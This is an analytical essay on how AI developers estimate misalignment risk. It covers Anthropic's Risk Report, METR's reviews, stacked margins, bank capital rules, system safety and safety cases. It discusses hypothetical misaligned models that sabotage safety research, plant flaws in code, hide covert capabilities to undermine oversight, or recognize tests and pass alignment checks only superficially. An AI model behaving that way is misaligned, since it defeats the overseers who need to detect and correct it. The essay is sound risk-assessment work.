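In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic tried to assess one danger as a whole, though without numbers. It considered whether a misaligned model with access to an organization's systems could use that access in ways that lead to catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or planting flaws in code. The report covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026, the most capable of which were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2.

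The assessment is structured as a calculation. Anthropic considers eight pathways to harm and three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do without safeguards, times the chance that the safeguards fail. Anthropic argues for most of these terms in separate claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm without safeguards | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
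|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, only in certain contexts | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Two further claims are that the eight pathways cover the important dangers and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The terms aren't independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. The absence of alarming evidence is reassuring if that claim is true, but if it is false, severe misalignment could be more likely than it looks and the safeguards would be less likely to catch it.

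An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. If the first claim is true, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1% and the chance that safeguards fail to contain it is 30%, so the risk is 0.3%. If the claim is false, the two chances are 5% and 90%, so the risk is 4.5%. With a 10% chance that the claim is false, the total risk is 0.72%, more than twice the 0.3% an assessor would get by taking the claim for granted. The limitations Anthropic lists include stronger covert abilities and the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Either would weaken several claims at once.

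Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" to allow for uncertainty, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is close to applying one margin at the end, since Anthropic made the allowance openly and applied it to the total. But neither rating has a number, so an outsider can't tell whether the change allowed for twice the risk or 100 times the risk. It's also impossible to tell how much caution is already built into the words "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

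METR's review in October supported the rating for different reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

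The reasons for a rating determine how long it lasts. Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is misaligned and a 50% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were. Another puts these chances at 50% and 1%. Both arrive at a risk of 0.5%. If the next model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe, the first assessor's figure rises to 1% and the second's to 50%. Jurkovic and colleagues are closer to the second assessor, so if they are right, the rating could soon be out of date.

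That may also be hard to notice. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in discussing Model 2 that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, Anthropic is losing its best measure of the margin it most depends on.

Other reviews show that outsiders can accept an overall risk rating and still dispute the judgments behind it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk that models automate AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed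 Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that the overall rating alone would not show.

Putting numbers on misalignment risk wouldn't solve these problems yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them, and it is hard to limit the risk confidently even for the next few months. Developers can at least measure miss rates and count attempts when they estimate misuse risk, whereas a calculated 95th percentile for misalignment would mostly reflect what the assessors already believed. Calculating it would still make their disagreements easier to find.

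### Room to argue the risk down

Replacing cautious estimates with best estimates could make it easier for a developer to reach the answer it wants. Stacked margins happen to give some protection against this. In the four-factor example, suppose every team lowers its estimate by reporting the 25th percentile as the median. The 95th percentile of the total then appears to be 0.0018 instead of 0.027, so the developer underestimates the risk. If the same teams had stacked their lowered 95th percentiles, they would have got about 0.05, which is still above the true 95th percentile.

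This is a serious argument for keeping cautious inputs until someone can check the best estimates. One way to check them is to compare the developer's old ranges with what happened later. If a developer has made 40 estimates of things like attempts, flags and later test scores, the outcome should have exceeded the stated 95th percentile about twice. If it exceeded it eight times, the ranges are too narrow, and an outsider can widen them without accusing anyone of dishonesty. This comparison also partly answers the objection that catastrophes are too rare to provide data, because many of the factors can be checked even though the final risk can't. However, it won't reveal a bad estimate of something that has never happened.

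Bank regulators ran into the same problem. Before the financial crisis, large banks could use their own models to judge how risky their assets were, and low estimates let them hold less capital. Basel III kept the risk calculations but added a minimum that doesn't depend on them, usually 3% of a bank's total exposure. If a bank with $100 billion of loans gives them a risk weight of only 20%, a capital requirement of 8% on the weighted amount comes to $1.6 billion, but the minimum requires $3 billion.

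### Safety without probabilities

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI. Leveson's first lesson is that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because accidents can happen when every part does what its designers intended. In 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the system was not designed to recognize such a truck, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Measuring each component's failure rate would not have revealed this danger, because it came from the combination of these two features of the design.

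Leveson prefers to specify states that a system must never enter and then make sure that a person or machine can keep it out of them. That controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system, and an accurate picture of it. When its classifiers were off for contractors, Anthropic had a goal and a way to act. But it couldn't observe the traffic because the same flag had turned off logging, and its picture of the system was wrong because it believed that the classifiers covered that traffic. This analysis explains the incident better than a miss rate does.

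Leveson's approach is less helpful for deciding how much protection is enough. No model that answers difficult questions can meet a rule that every harmful request be blocked, so a developer still has to choose a miss rate. The approach works best for conditions a developer can guarantee, such as keeping a test network disconnected from the internet.

Safety cases can combine the two approaches, since they can contain both calculations and the reasons for trusting them. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the practice. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965 and start them during design. AI safety cases usually come after development and rely on tests not having found a problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made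 throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision already made. A safety case is a good place to explain why two monitors should fail independently, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the four-factor example, halving the safeguards' miss rate would lower the expected number of incidents from 0.0074 to 0.0037 a year. If an average incident does $100 million of harm, the improvement is worth about $370,000 a year. A developer that only compared costs with benefits would reject it if it cost $600,000. Under the British rule, the developer would have to pay for it if "grossly disproportionate"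 means more than three times the benefit.

The multiple of three is a single, visible margin in favor of safety that doesn't require anyone to exaggerate the risk. It also gives a developer a reason to keep reducing risk after meeting a limit. But a developer could take every practicable measure and still have a model that is too dangerous to release. For the same reason, British regulators also set an upper limit on risk, with a guideline of a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death for a member of the public.

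AI developers could likewise set a few requirements that apply however low the estimated risk is. Classifiers would have to run on every route to a dangerous model, tests with weakened safeguards would have to take place on networks confirmed to be closed, and logging would have to stay on wherever blocking was off. Mehta applies this idea on a small scale by setting a minimum score. Without it, the formula would treat a powerful model in complete isolation as nearly harmless, because the model would score almost zero for reach, even though the isolation might end.

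Fixed requirements add another layer of caution, which is wasteful when the calculation is right. They are easiest to justify when they have few drawbacks and guard against mistakes in the calculation. Counting the exchanges that classifiers check meets both conditions. A rule that every developer must block all questions about virology doesn't, because it would deny researchers useful answers even where a good estimate showed the danger was small.
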